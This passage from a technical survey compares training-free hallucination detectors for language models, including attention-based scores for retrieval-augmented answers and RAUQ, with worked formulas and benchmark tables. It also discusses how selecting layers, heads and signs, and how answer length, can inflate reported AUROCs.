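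HARP reached an AUROC of 0.928 on TriviaQA, 0.075 above the best earlier method in the comparison. However, Hu and colleagues define hallucinations only for questions that the model answers correctly in at least one of several attempts. This leaves out facts the model never learned, so the figure is not comparable with HaloScope's published results.

### Replications

The OpenHalDet benchmark gives much lower figures for HaloScope, although two of HaloScope's three authors helped write it. Li and colleagues report that HaloScope's AUROC on question answering is 0.592 for Qwen3-8B and 0.566 for Qwen3-14B, compared with 0.809 and 0.740 for SAPLMA. OpenHalDet's results for the two Llama models are identical on many datasets, which suggests a copying error. HaloScope is also close to chance in PARALLAX, another benchmark.

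The OpenHalDet version differs from the original in ways that probably hurt it. Like the benchmark's version of EigenScore, it averages over the answer's tokens and uses the final layer, although the original worked best in the middle layers. But it also uses more labels than the original, choosing the number of directions, the threshold and whether high scores mean true or false by checking them against the labels of the whole training set.

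SAPLMA, a classifier trained with true labels, also uses the final layer in this benchmark and extracts useful information from it. HaloScope's poor results therefore suggest that, at least in this layer, the directions of greatest variance are not the ones that best separate true answers from false ones.

*SpanUQ* (2026) reports a much higher average AUROC of 0.820 for a method it calls HaloScope. This version reduces the averaged final-layer hidden states with principal component analysis and trains a logistic regression on about 17,000 answers. The description doesn't mention pseudo-labels, so the method appears to be a supervised probe, not a replication of HaloScope.

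## Attention statistics for answers that depart from a supplied text

Many chatbots search a collection of documents and put the passages they find into the prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The answer should follow those passages, so a detector has to check whether the model used them, not whether it knows the fact. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) defines faithfulness strictly by the retrieved text, excluding outside knowledge and the model's memory.

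An answer can therefore be true without being supported by the supplied text, like the date added to the summary about *Pride and Prejudice* in the earlier example. A summary that repeats a wrong drug dose from a medical record is faithful to its source, even though the dose is false. A score that measures whether an answer matches the information stored in the model could misclassify both.

Attention maps seem well suited to detecting answers that depart from a supplied text because they contain the weight that each answer token gives to each source token. LLM-Check's scores ignore the boundary between source and answer, and did poorly on RAGTruth's news summaries. The attention methods below all use that boundary.

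### The lookback ratio

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, compare the attention that the model gives to the prompt with the attention it gives to its own answer so far. Suppose the prompt has N tokens and the model is about to write answer token t. For one attention head,

A(context) = total attention on the prompt / N

A(new) = total attention on the answer so far / (t − 1)

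lookback ratio = A(context) / (A(context) + A(new))

Suppose the prompt has 100 tokens, the answer has 4 so far, and a head gives 80% of its attention to the prompt. The average attention per token is 0.008 for the prompt and 0.05 for the answer, so the ratio is 0.14. If the answer has 20 tokens and the head still gives 80% to the prompt, the averages are 0.008 and 0.01, and the ratio is 0.44. The ratio therefore depends on the position in the answer as well as on the use of the source. *LEMON* (2026), which uses the same features, sets A(new) to zero for the first answer token, which has no earlier answer tokens to attend to.

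The ratio has a fixed formula, but Lookback Lens is a supervised probe. It averages each head's ratio over a stretch of text and trains a logistic regression on these averages, with one input per head (1,024 for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat).

The errors in the training data were ones that LLaMA-2-7B-Chat made while summarizing 1,000 news articles and answering 2,655 questions about supplied documents. GPT-4o marked the unsupported spans, and people agreed with its judgments on 97% of 70 summaries and 94% of 50 answers. Chuang and colleagues decided against an existing dataset in which GPT-3.5 had written the hallucinated examples, because a classifier might learn to recognize the source of the text instead of the errors.

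The table compares AUROCs for Lookback Lens and a probe trained on layer 28's hidden states. Some tests use the spans that GPT-4o marked, and others use every window of eight tokens.

| Test | Lookback Lens, trained on questions | Lookback Lens, trained on summaries | Hidden-state probe, trained on questions | Hidden-state probe, trained on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked spans, same task | 0.912 | 0.888 | 0.914 | 0.833 |
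| Marked spans, other task | 0.853 | 0.820 | 0.836 | 0.847 |
| Windows, same task | 0.871 | 0.853 | 0.973 | 0.952 |
| Windows, other task | 0.661 | 0.660 | 0.577 | 0.588 |

Testing on windows is closer to real use, since a user doesn't know in advance where an error begins and ends. On windows from a new task, Lookback Lens does better than the hidden-state probe, but its score of 0.66 is still weak. The probe's very high scores when trained and tested on the same task may be partly an artifact. Neighboring windows share most of their tokens, so the test would be too easy if windows from one answer appeared in both the training and test data.

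Averaging the ratio over all heads would avoid the need for labels, but in the trained classifier, more attention to the prompt is evidence against hallucination for some heads and evidence of hallucination for others. When Chuang and colleagues trained the classifier on questions and tested it on marked spans in summaries, the ten heads with the most positive weights gave an AUROC of 0.651, the ten with the most negative weights gave 0.595, and all the heads together gave 0.853. They suggest that the heads with negative weights help the model keep its answer consistent with what it has already written.

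### TOHA: joining the answer to the prompt

*Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (Bazarova, Volodichev et al., 2025) proposes TOHA, which measures how strongly attention ties the answer to the prompt. TOHA treats one head's attention map as a graph of tokens, with the distance between two tokens equal to 1 minus the attention weight between them. It sets the distance between every pair of prompt tokens to zero, which in effect merges the prompt into one node. The score is the length of the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of edges that joins every answer token to the prompt, directly or through other answer tokens.

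Suppose the prompt has two tokens and the answer has three, with these attention weights:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer 1** | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Answer 2** | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| **Answer 3** | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The distance from an answer token to the merged prompt is 1 minus its largest weight on any one prompt token, which gives 0.3, 0.7 and 0.7 for the three answer tokens. The distance is 0.5 between the first and second answer tokens, 0.9 between the first and third, and 0.8 between the second and third. The shortest tree joins the first token to the prompt (0.3), the second to the first (0.5) and the third to the prompt (0.7). Its length is 1.5, or 0.5 per answer token. This per-token value is between 0 and 1, and a higher value signals a hallucination.

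The TOHA score is quite different from a measure of total attention to the prompt. A token that spreads all its attention evenly over 20 prompt tokens has a lookback ratio of 1, but its distance from the prompt is 0.95. If instead the first answer token gives all its attention to one prompt token, and each later token gives all its attention to the token before it, the TOHA score is 0, even though only the first answer token attends to the prompt.

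Merging the prompt is essential to TOHA. On questions from MS MARCO, a dataset of search queries with supporting passages, its AUROC was 0.65 on one model and 0.76 on another. When Bazarova and colleagues used the spanning tree of the whole graph instead, AUROC fell to 0.37 and 0.38.

### How TOHA selects its heads

TOHA uses labelled answers to select attention heads, although Bazarova and colleagues call it training-free. For each head, it calculates the average score per token on hallucinated answers and subtracts the average on supported ones. It ranks the heads by this difference, then tries the top one, the top two and so on up to ten, and keeps the number that gives the highest AUROC on the same labelled answers. The final score is the average over the selected heads. The main experiments use 100 labelled answers, and 50 work nearly as well.

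The same four heads in Mistral-7B and the same three in Llama-2-7B separated the answers well on several datasets, so they probably weren't selected by chance. That was a real risk because the heads were chosen from about a thousand using 100 answers.

A variant of TOHA averages the scores of four **copying heads**, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern in the text and copy what followed it. This variant needs no labels because researchers can identify these heads without examples of hallucination.

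| Model and dataset | TOHA with selected heads | TOHA with copying heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, CoQA | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Llama-2-7B, MS MARCO | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Mistral-7B, CoQA | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Mistral-7B, MS MARCO | 0.76 | 0.66 |

The variant scores almost as well on Llama-2-7B but at least 0.10 lower on Mistral-7B. It is the only version of TOHA that is both label-free and single-pass.

In hallucinated answers, the selected heads often attend strongly to the first token of the text, as copying heads do when there is nothing to copy. This is puzzling because, if that token counts as part of the prompt, strong attention to it should shorten the tree and make the answer look supported. The explanation may be that these heads give even more weight to a single source token when there is something to copy.

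### Results and cost

The next table gives AUROCs for TOHA with labelled head selection. Maximum entropy measures the model's uncertainty about its next token. SelfCheckGPT compares the answer with 20 additional samples. The Llama-3.1 tests covered only three of the datasets.

| Model | Score | MS MARCO | News summaries | CoQA | SQuAD | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Attention Score | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
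| | Maximum entropy | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| | SelfCheckGPT | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| | TOHA | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Attention Score | – | – | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| | Maximum entropy | – | – | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| | SelfCheckGPT | – | – | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| | TOHA | – | – | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.65 |

TOHA clearly beats the Attention Score in every comparison. It is strongest on CoQA and SQuAD, but the labels there probably make the task easier. Bazarova and colleagues labelled an answer as supported if it matched the reference exactly, and as hallucinated only if it shared little wording with the reference and GPT-4o confirmed the error. This leaves out most borderline answers and favors a method that detects copying. TOHA scores much lower on the MS MARCO questions and news summaries from RAGTruth, where people marked naturally occurring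 errors.

The spanning tree seems more informative than the lookback ratio. When Bazarova and colleagues applied the same head selection to lookback-style ratios, the AUROC with Llama-2-7B was 0.76 on CoQA and 0.59 on XSum, compared with 0.90 and 0.68 for TOHA.

TOHA took about a seventh as long as SelfCheckGPT did using one additional answer, and not much longer than the entropy score. It works less well on one-word answers, for which the tree has very few edges.

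### ReDeEP: copied text and stored knowledge

*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) measures the model's use of the source and its use of stored knowledge separately. Its **external context score** compares an answer token with the 10% of source tokens that receive the most attention from it in one head. The score is the cosine similarity between the answer token's hidden state and the average of those source tokens' final-layer hidden states.

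The **parametric knowledge score** measures how much a layer's feedforward network changes the model's prediction. ReDeEP applies the unembedding matrix to the hidden state just before and just after the network's update, which gives two sets of next-token probabilities. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them, which is 0 if they are identical and at most 0.69. For example, if the update changes the probabilities of "Norway" and "Sweden" from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is 0.37. Sun and colleagues interpret a large change as the network adding stored knowledge.

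The hallucination score combines the two:

α × (knowledge scores of selected layers) − β × (context scores of selected heads)

The two scores have fixed formulas, but combining them uses labels. Sun and colleagues select late layers whose knowledge scores correlate with hallucination and fit the weights α and β by regression. They focus on copying heads, which they identify from the model's weights. A second version of ReDeEP works on chunks of text and uses an external embedding model in place of the hidden states.

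In LLaMA-2-7B-chat, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had higher context scores on truthful answers than on hallucinated ones. A difference in nearly every head suggests that the score mostly reflects general similarity between the source and the answer rather than anything specific to copying heads. In another experiment, Sun and colleagues added noise to copying heads and amplified the selected feedforward networks. Both changes disrupted the model's predictions of truthful answers more than the same changes to nearby components did, but the experiment didn't measure whether they cause hallucinations.

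On RAGTruth, the chunk version had an AUROC of 0.746 with LLaMA-2-7B, 0.824 with LLaMA-2-13B and 0.729 with LLaMA-3-8B. The supervised probe SAPLMA reached 0.704, 0.803 and 0.709. Some baselines, including perplexity, have identical results for the two LLaMA-2 models, which is probably a copying error.

Bazarova and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.68 and 0.77 for ReDeEP with the two LLaMA-2 models on the whole of RAGTruth, compared with 0.70 and 0.80 for TOHA. With the 7B model, ReDeEP's AUROC fell to 0.54 on the question task alone and 0.52 on news summaries alone, while TOHA's fell to 0.65 and 0.56. Both methods may do better on RAGTruth's third task, writing text from structured data. Pooling the tasks could also inflate the AUROC if one task has more hallucinations and higher typical scores than the others, because telling the tasks apart would then raise a method's AUROC.

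### Attention to the source is not support

A model can attend to the right passage and still misreport it. Sun and colleagues took hallucinated answers from LLaMA-2-7B-chat and identified the source passage that received the most attention while the model wrote the false span. In 77.5% of cases, GPT-4o judged that this passage could reveal the error.

Suppose a source says that a therapy had no effect on mortality, but the answer says it reduces mortality. Both "therapy" and "mortality" appear in the source, so the answer tokens can attend strongly to the matching words. The error is in how the answer relates the two words, which a sum of attention weights doesn't capture.

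Attention to the prompt may go to a sink that adds almost nothing to the output, but the lookback ratio still counts it as use of the source.

Low attention to the source is just as hard to interpret. A model may take a fact from the source in the first few words of a correct answer, then attend mostly to those words for the rest of the sentence. The later tokens would have low lookback ratios even though the source supports them.

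### Removing the source

A more direct way to test whether an answer depends on the source is to take the source away. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, runs a model over the same finished answer twice, once with the source in the prompt and once without it. The score for a sentence is

gap = average of [log p(token, with source) − log p(token, without source)]

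A small gap between the log probabilities of a sentence's tokens with and without the source is a sign that the source doesn't support the sentence. If a typical token has a probability of 0.8 with the source and 0.2 without it, the gap is 1.39. If the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.45, the gap is only 0.11. The calculation uses token probabilities, not attention maps or hidden states, and needs labels only to set a cut-off. It takes two passes over one answer but no additional samples. The model that computes the probabilities can be different from the one that wrote the answer.

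Bouke compared the gap with trained verifiers, models built to check whether a text supports a claim. All the errors occurred naturally. RAGTruth supplied 600 answers with 4,191 sentences, TofuEval supplied meeting summaries, and the sample from RAGBench contained mostly short answers to questions. The table gives AUROCs for individual sentences. A 14-billion-parameter model computed the gap, and another model of that size served as the LLM judge.

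| Method | RAGTruth | TofuEval | RAGBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
| AlignScore (trained verifier) | 0.791 | 0.783 | 0.650 |
| MiniCheck (trained verifier) | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| LLM judge | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |

The gap does better than perplexity, which reached 0.657 on RAGTruth, but the trained verifiers and the judge are more accurate on all three benchmarks. On RAGTruth, the gap's AUROC ranged only from 0.717 to 0.745 across six models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Giving every sentence its whole answer's average gap, instead of scoring each sentence separately, reduced the AUROC from 0.745 to 0.690.

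Measuring the gap with the 1.5-billion-parameter model takes about 1/47 of the judge's computation. But MiniCheck takes only about 1.7 times as much computation as the gap does with this model, and its AUROC on RAGTruth is 0.11 higher, so a user who can run a trained verifier has little reason to prefer the gap. The case for the gap is stronger in a language or subject with no good verifier, although Bouke tested only English text.

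The gap works worst on RAGBench, probably because a model can often answer a short factual question from memory. A fully supported sentence then stays likely even without the source. The opposite error can occur when an unsupported sentence becomes more likely only because the source is about the same topic.

An answer can therefore depend on a source that does not support it. *Attributing Response to Context* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes passages that cause a model to give an answer from passages that support the answer. Its method identifies causes by removing one source sentence at a time and measuring the change in the model's predictions. Passages that cause an answer often support it too. Bouke used a similar method to find the passage on which each of 120 supported sentences depended most, and three annotators judged that the passage fully supported the sentence in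 58% of cases and at least partly supported it in 82.5%.

### LatentAudit: distance from the evidence

Yu, Xing and Han (2026), in *LatentAudit*, compare the answer's hidden states with a vector for the evidence. They average the hidden states of eight distinctive answer tokens at a middle layer to get a vector *a*. An external embedding model turns the evidence into a second vector, which a linear map converts to the same number of coordinates, giving *e*. The score is the Mahalanobis distance

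D = √((a − e)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − e))

where Σ is a covariance matrix estimated from 200 calibration examples. The distance gives more weight to directions in which the data normally vary little. For example, if two independent coordinates have variances of 4 and 0.25, a difference of 1 in both gives D² = 1/4 + 1/0.25 = 4.25, almost all of it from the second coordinate.

With Llama-3-8B on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, LatentAudit had an AUROC of 0.942, close to the 0.948 of a GPT-4o judge. The calculation added only 0.77 milliseconds.

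Most of this accuracy depends on fitting the linear map to the calibration examples. The AUROC was 0.648 without a map, 0.778 with a map from principal component analysis, which uses no labels, and 0.942 with the fitted map. The fitted version is not training-free, although Yu and colleagues describe the method as needing no training because the map is so simple.

The errors were also artificial, because the researchers made hallucinated examples by replacing the evidence with contradictory text. The results therefore provide little information about errors that a model makes while reading the correct evidence. A detector could do well just by recognizing the altered passages, a problem similar to the one Chuang and colleagues wanted to avoid.

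A harder test included evidence on the same topic but from the wrong source, and evidence with key parts missing. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document, LatentAudit separated supported answers from contradicted ones with AUROCs of about 0.99 on four models. When the evidence was only incomplete, the AUROCs fell to between 0.82 and 0.86. Of these cases, incomplete evidence is the closest to a summary that adds a plausible detail missing from its source.

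## Choosing the layer, token, head and sign

TOHA has no fitted weights, but it needs labelled answers to select its attention heads, and HaloScope needs them to select its layer. Any training-free score can come to depend on labels in this way. A formula such as the log-determinant gives a different result for each layer, head and choice of tokens. If researchers try them all on labelled answers and publish the highest AUROC, they have used labels to build the detector. The published figure will also tend to be too high, because the best of many noisy results is partly due to chance.

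### The layers behind LLM-Check's results

Sriramanan and colleagues report the best result over all layers for both of LLM-Check's scores. All three models have 32 layers, and the best layer varies by model and score.

| Score | Llama-2-7B | Vicuna-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Score | Layer 20 (0.584) | Layer 15 (0.582) | Layer 15 (0.571) |
| Attention Score | Layer 21 (0.723) | Layer 19 (0.717) | Layer 23 (0.682) |

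In their layer-by-layer results for Llama-2-7B, the Hidden Score's AUROC hardly changes between layers, while the Attention Score's oscillates strongly. The best layer also depends on the measure of success. Layer 21 has the highest AUROC for the Attention Score, but if a user accepts false alarms on 5% of correct passages, layer 19 catches 23% of the hallucinated ones and layer 21 only 15%. On single sentences from biographies, even early layers could be the best.

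Sriramanan and colleagues also tested whether a few labelled examples are enough to find a good layer. Their results for 5, 20 and 50 pairs of passages agreed fairly well with those for the full set of 167 pairs, and they conclude that layers 19 to 23 are close to optimal for the Attention Score in a model of this size. But the smaller sets are subsets of the full one, so some agreement is inevitable. Estimates from five pairs are also noisy, since the AUROC of a useless score on that few pairs has a standard deviation of 0.19. It would be better to choose the layer using 50 pairs and measure the AUROC on the other 117.

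### The best of 32 useless layers

A short calculation, which does not come from any of the papers, shows how much a search over layers can inflate a result. On n₁ hallucinated and n₂ correct answers, the AUROC of a useless score averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of

√((n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12n₁n₂))

LLM-Check's main experiment has 167 passages in each class, which fits the published percentages. For example, a detection rate of 3.59% is 6 out of 167. With classes of this size, the AUROC of a random score has a standard deviation of 0.0316.

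The highest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 32 useless layers would therefore have an AUROC of 0.5 + 2.07 × 0.0316 = 0.565 on average. The next table gives the same calculation for other sample sizes and for a search over the 1,024 heads of a model such as Llama-2-7B.

| Answers in each class | Standard deviation | Best of 32 layers | Best of 1,024 heads |
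|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.058 | 0.620 | 0.689 |
| 167 | 0.032 | 0.565 | 0.603 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.527 | 0.542 |

The Hidden Score reaches 0.584 with Llama-2-7B. If 32 independent layers were all useless, the best of them would score only 0.019 lower on average, and it would reach 0.584 about 12% of the time.

Each layer revises the hidden states from the one before, so neighboring layers tend to rank the passages similarly, and the inflation is smaller than it would be if the layers were independent. If all 32 layers ranked the passages identically, a useless score would reach 0.584 only 0.4% of the time. The true probability is between 0.4% and 12%, so the Hidden Score probably carries some information here, but not much.

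The Attention Score's AUROC of 0.723 is seven standard deviations above chance, so a search over 32 layers that all perform at chance could not have produced it. The search may still have inflated it. If layers 19 to 23 each had a true AUROC of 0.69, with independent errors, the best of the five would average about 0.72.

### When the sign changes

A detector also needs a rule for whether high or low values signal a hallucination. Dahlem and colleagues show that the correct rule can differ between datasets, even with the same statistic and model. On HaluEval, an average of 47.5% of hallucinated answers were in the lowest third for conductance, their measure of how easily attention passes information between groups of tokens. On the medical dataset MedHallu, 45.1% were in the highest third. If conductance were unrelated to hallucination, both figures would be about 33%.

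A detector with its sign chosen on HaluEval would therefore do worse than chance on MedHallu. Dahlem and colleagues avoid this by reporting the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC. They state that this uses the labels and measures whether a statistic carries a signal, not how well a label-free detector would work. The rule also raises the average result for a useless score from 0.5 to 0.525 when each class has 167 answers. Picking the best layer and sign from 32 independent layers would raise it to 0.574.

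They estimate that a user needs 50 to 100 labelled examples to set the sign and the cut-off. This seems reasonable for the sign. If a score's true AUROC is 0.6, a balanced set of 50 answers would give the wrong sign about 11% of the time, and a set of 100 about 4%. But a new type of question may need a new labelled set. Even within a dataset, the sign for conductance was the same for short and long answers in only 7 of 12 combinations of model and dataset.

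With a fixed sign, the Attention Score can also beat random rejection on one dataset and do worse than random on another. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova et al., 2025) tested it on twelve datasets with Llama-3.1-8B. Its prediction rejection ratio (PRR), where 0 means random rejection, was 0.258 on news summaries from CNN/DailyMail but −0.295 on medical questions from MedQUAD.

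The choice of tokens can reverse the sign too. On the science questions in SciQ, the Attention Score had a PRR of −0.142 when it averaged over the prompt and the answer, and 0.124 when it averaged over the answer alone.

The sign can depend on the type of error. Sriramanan and colleagues found that low perplexity helped detect wrong entities, such as names, while high perplexity helped detect wrong relations. They suggest flagging a range of values instead of everything above a single cut-off, but a range has two cut-offs, and setting both takes more labels.

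### Choosing without the test labels

The simplest remedy is to fix the layer in advance. Chen and colleagues use the middle layer for EigenScore on all three models and four datasets. They compare layers only on LLaMA-7B with CoQA, so even if they chose the layer from that comparison, the other 11 pairings of model and dataset are a fairer test. *PARALLAX* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, fixes its layers at 60%, 70%, 80% and 85% of a model's depth, a rule that can be applied to models of any size. In a 32-layer model, the first two are roughly layers 19 and 22, close to those Sriramanan and colleagues recommend.

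Another option is to average over all the layers, which removes the need to choose one but includes layers that carry little information. In the LapEigvals experiments, the Attention Score did somewhat worse with all layers combined than with the best one. The gap arises partly because averaging weakens the signal and partly because picking the best layer inflates the result. Averaging can also replace the choice of layer with a choice of how to combine them. Dahlem and colleagues combine all layers and heads, using a mean, a median, a standard deviation or the average of the most extreme quarter, and they acknowledge that this is a modeling choice.

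A third option is to choose the layer without labels. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of coordinates needed to describe how the hidden states vary. Its rule picks the layer where this number first clearly peaks, and this rule outperformed the other selection criteria in tests on question answering and summarization. The paper also proposes a fixed token position, the end of the first generated sentence instead of the end of the whole answer. Both rules were designed for probes on hidden states, so the best layer for a log-determinant may be different.

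Any such criterion should have to beat a random choice. In a study of supervised detectors that locate hallucinated spans, *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) compared layers chosen by a published criterion with one randomly chosen set. The random layers did as well or better, although a single random set is weak evidence against the criterion. Few papers include this control, even though it is easy to run.

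When labels are available, it is better to use them openly. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) does this for supervised probes with a method called LayerMix. LayerMix scores each layer by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a probe on part of the labelled data and evaluates it on the rest. It then averages the probes from the five best layers. It does not use the test answers to select the layers.

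### RAUQ: picking heads by their attention to the previous token

The most thoroughly tested label-free criterion is part of Recurrent Attention-based Uncertainty Quantification (RAUQ), which Vazhentsev and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. RAUQ combines attention with token probabilities in a single pass.

It starts from an observation about a few attention heads. When asked what Henry VIII is holding in a portrait, Llama-3.1-8B included a falcon in its answer, but he is holding gloves and a dagger. One head in layer 29 attended strongly to the previous token throughout the answer, except at "falcon", where that attention dropped sharply. Most other heads attended little to the previous token at any point. Averaging over all the heads in a layer largely hid the difference between correct and incorrect answers.

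RAUQ therefore selects one head per layer, the one whose answer tokens give the most attention, on average, to the token just before them. It makes this choice separately for every answer. The method then updates a confidence value c at each token with the rule that SAUQ later adopted:

cᵢ = αpᵢ + (1 − α)aᵢcᵢ₋₁

where pᵢ is the probability of token i and aᵢ, in place of SAUQ's participation ratio, is the attention that the token gives to the previous one in the selected head. The weight α is 0.2 for base models, which have had no training to follow instructions. A low confidence value carries over to later tokens, so a model that makes an uncertain guess and then continues fluently still gets a lower score.

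Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, and the second gives half its attention to the first. The first two confidence values are then 0.9 and 0.52. If the third token also gives half its attention to the previous one, its confidence is 0.40, but if it gives only 5%, its confidence is 0.21. The layer's uncertainty is the average negative logarithm of the three confidence values, which is 0.56 in the first case and 0.77 in the second. Perplexity is the same in both cases. RAUQ computes this uncertainty for each layer in the middle third of the model and keeps the highest value.

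Vazhentsev and colleagues write that LLM-Check's Attention Score also uses attention to the previous token, but its formula uses each token's attention to itself, which is one place away in the attention map. The two signals are compatible, because RAUQ's uncertainty and the Attention Score both rise if a token shifts attention from its predecessor to itself.

### RAUQ's results on twelve datasets

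Of the twelve datasets, seven are for question answering, three for summarization and two for translation. The table gives the average PRR over all of them.

| Score | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Falcon-3-10B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Score | 0.069 | 0.078 | 0.087 | 0.094 |
| EigenScore | 0.202 | 0.240 | 0.220 | 0.196 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.230 | 0.240 | 0.257 | 0.268 |
| Perplexity | 0.370 | 0.331 | 0.385 | 0.326 |
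| RAUQ | 0.413 | 0.335 | 0.422 | 0.351 |

RAUQ has the highest average on all four models and adds 0.3% to the running time, while semantic entropy adds 450%. But its lead over perplexity is small, and much of it comes from SciQ. Without that dataset, the average lead is 0.023 on Llama and 0.019 on Gemma, and perplexity is slightly ahead on Qwen and Falcon. On SciQ, the probability of the whole answer, not averaged over tokens, does better than RAUQ on Qwen and Gemma and slightly worse on Llama and Falcon. RAUQ's average AUROC is 0.716, and perplexity's is 0.710.

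The ablations give better evidence for the method's parts. Using Llama-3.1-8B, Vazhentsev and colleagues added the parts to the Attention Score one at a time. Leaving out the prompt raised the average PRR from 0.069 to 0.101, and selecting heads by RAUQ's rule raised it to 0.144. Adding token probabilities and the running confidence value, which completes the method, raised it to 0.413. Selecting heads without labels therefore helps, but most of the improvement comes from this last step. Even with the selected heads, the Attention Score had a negative PRR on three of the twelve datasets.

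Using labels to choose the head did not improve on RAUQ's own rule. Fixing the best head in each layer with 100 labelled answers per task gave an average PRR of 0.394, compared with 0.395 for the rule. In 11 of the 13 layers used, the head the rule picked most often was the same for CoQA and French–English translation.

The choice of layer also matters little for RAUQ. On six datasets, the best single layer had a PRR of 0.385, the middle third of the layers 0.380 and all the layers together 0.377. The token probabilities RAUQ uses are the same whichever layer is chosen, which may partly explain why it is so much less sensitive to the layer than the Attention Score.

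Some scores for a single method differ more between experiments than scores for different methods do within one experiment. RAUQ's PRR on CNN/DailyMail with Llama-3.1-8B is 0.452 in the main results but 0.157 and 0.189 in two of the ablations. Small differences in the averages therefore deserve little weight.

RAUQ also misses confident errors. Vazhentsev and colleagues checked the 20 TruthfulQA answers with the highest uncertainty and found that 95% were wrong. Of the 20 with the lowest uncertainty, half were wrong, mostly because they repeated common misconceptions.

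Whether RAUQ outperforms supervised methods depends on their training data. On ten datasets with Llama-3.1-8B, RAUQ's average PRR was 0.432. Seven supervised methods trained on the same task as the test averaged between 0.194 and 0.538, and four of them clearly beat RAUQ. When the researchers trained these methods on the other datasets instead, the best average was 0.279.

Labels influenced two of RAUQ's settings. The researchers chose α on a small set of outside data with Llama-3.1-8B and used the same value for every base model, so the results on the other base models are a fair test. For instruction-tuned models, they changed α to 0.9 and replaced the token's probability with a measure based on entropy. They chose the entropy measure using labelled results from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the two instruction-tuned models in the comparison. RAUQ averaged 0.379 on those two models, against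 0.365 for mean token entropy, so its lead there is less certain.

### What an evaluation should state

An evaluation of a training-free score should state how many layers, heads, sets of tokens and signs the researchers tried, and which labelled answers they used to choose among them. The researchers should compute the final AUROC on different answers. If there are too few labelled answers to split this way, the paper should give the result for a layer fixed in advance alongside the result for the best layer, and preferably the results for every layer.

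Researchers should also fix the sign before the test and use the same sign for every dataset. An AUROC of 0.35 should stay 0.35 in the table rather than be flipped to 0.65, because a user who relied on the published sign would get 0.35. If researchers set the sign separately for each dataset, they should say how many labelled answers this took.

A permutation test can show whether the best result from a search is better than chance would produce. Researchers keep every score fixed, shuffle the labels, and repeat the whole search for the best layer, head and sign. After a thousand shuffles, they can see how often shuffled labels give a result as good as the published one. The test doesn't assume anything about how similar the layers are, and it is quick because the model doesn't have to run again.

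## Answer length and correctness labels

A permutation test can show that a score does better than chance, but not why. If the answers labelled as hallucinations are longer than the others, a score that rises with length will pass the test. Geometric scores are vulnerable to this because their formulas depend on answer length and, in many experiments, so do the labels.

### How length enters the scores

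Suppose that in one attention head, every token attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens. The first token then gives itself a weight of 1, the second gives itself 1/2, and the i-th gives itself 1/i. The Attention Score takes the average logarithm of these weights, so for m tokens it is

−(log 1 + log 2 + … + log m) / m

which is −1.51 for 10 tokens, −3.64 for 100 and −5.91 for 1,000, although the head follows the same rule each time. Dividing by m doesn't remove the dependence, because each new token has a lower self-attention weight than all the tokens before it and pulls the average down.

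A prompt reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. After a 50-token prompt, a 5-token answer scores −3.06 and a 50-token answer scores −3.64. The 0.58 difference is about three times the gap between the highest and lowest average scores that Sriramanan and colleagues found for three groups of passages. LLM-Check treats high scores as a sign of hallucination, so this head would make long answers look more reliable. Other heads may behave differently. A head that always gives the current token a fifth of its attention would score nearly the same at any length.

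The Hidden Score falls with length for a related reason. Later tokens add less new volume once earlier ones have filled many of the available directions. If hidden states were random vectors in a 200-dimensional space, the score would be about 0.28 lower for 100 tokens than for 10. According to Dahlem and colleagues, centering and normalizing the matrix also makes the score depend on log(n − 1), where n is the number of tokens. This term doubles from 2.3 to 4.6 as a text grows from 11 tokens to 101.

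Length probably affects EigenScore mainly because longer answers vary more in wording. An answer that exactly repeats another adds no new direction to the set of hidden states, and long answers seldom repeat exactly. If each token has a 95% chance of being the model's first choice, a two-token answer has its most likely wording 90% of the time, but a 20-token answer only 36% of the time. The hidden states of ten long answers will therefore tend to span more directions, even if the answers all mean the same thing.

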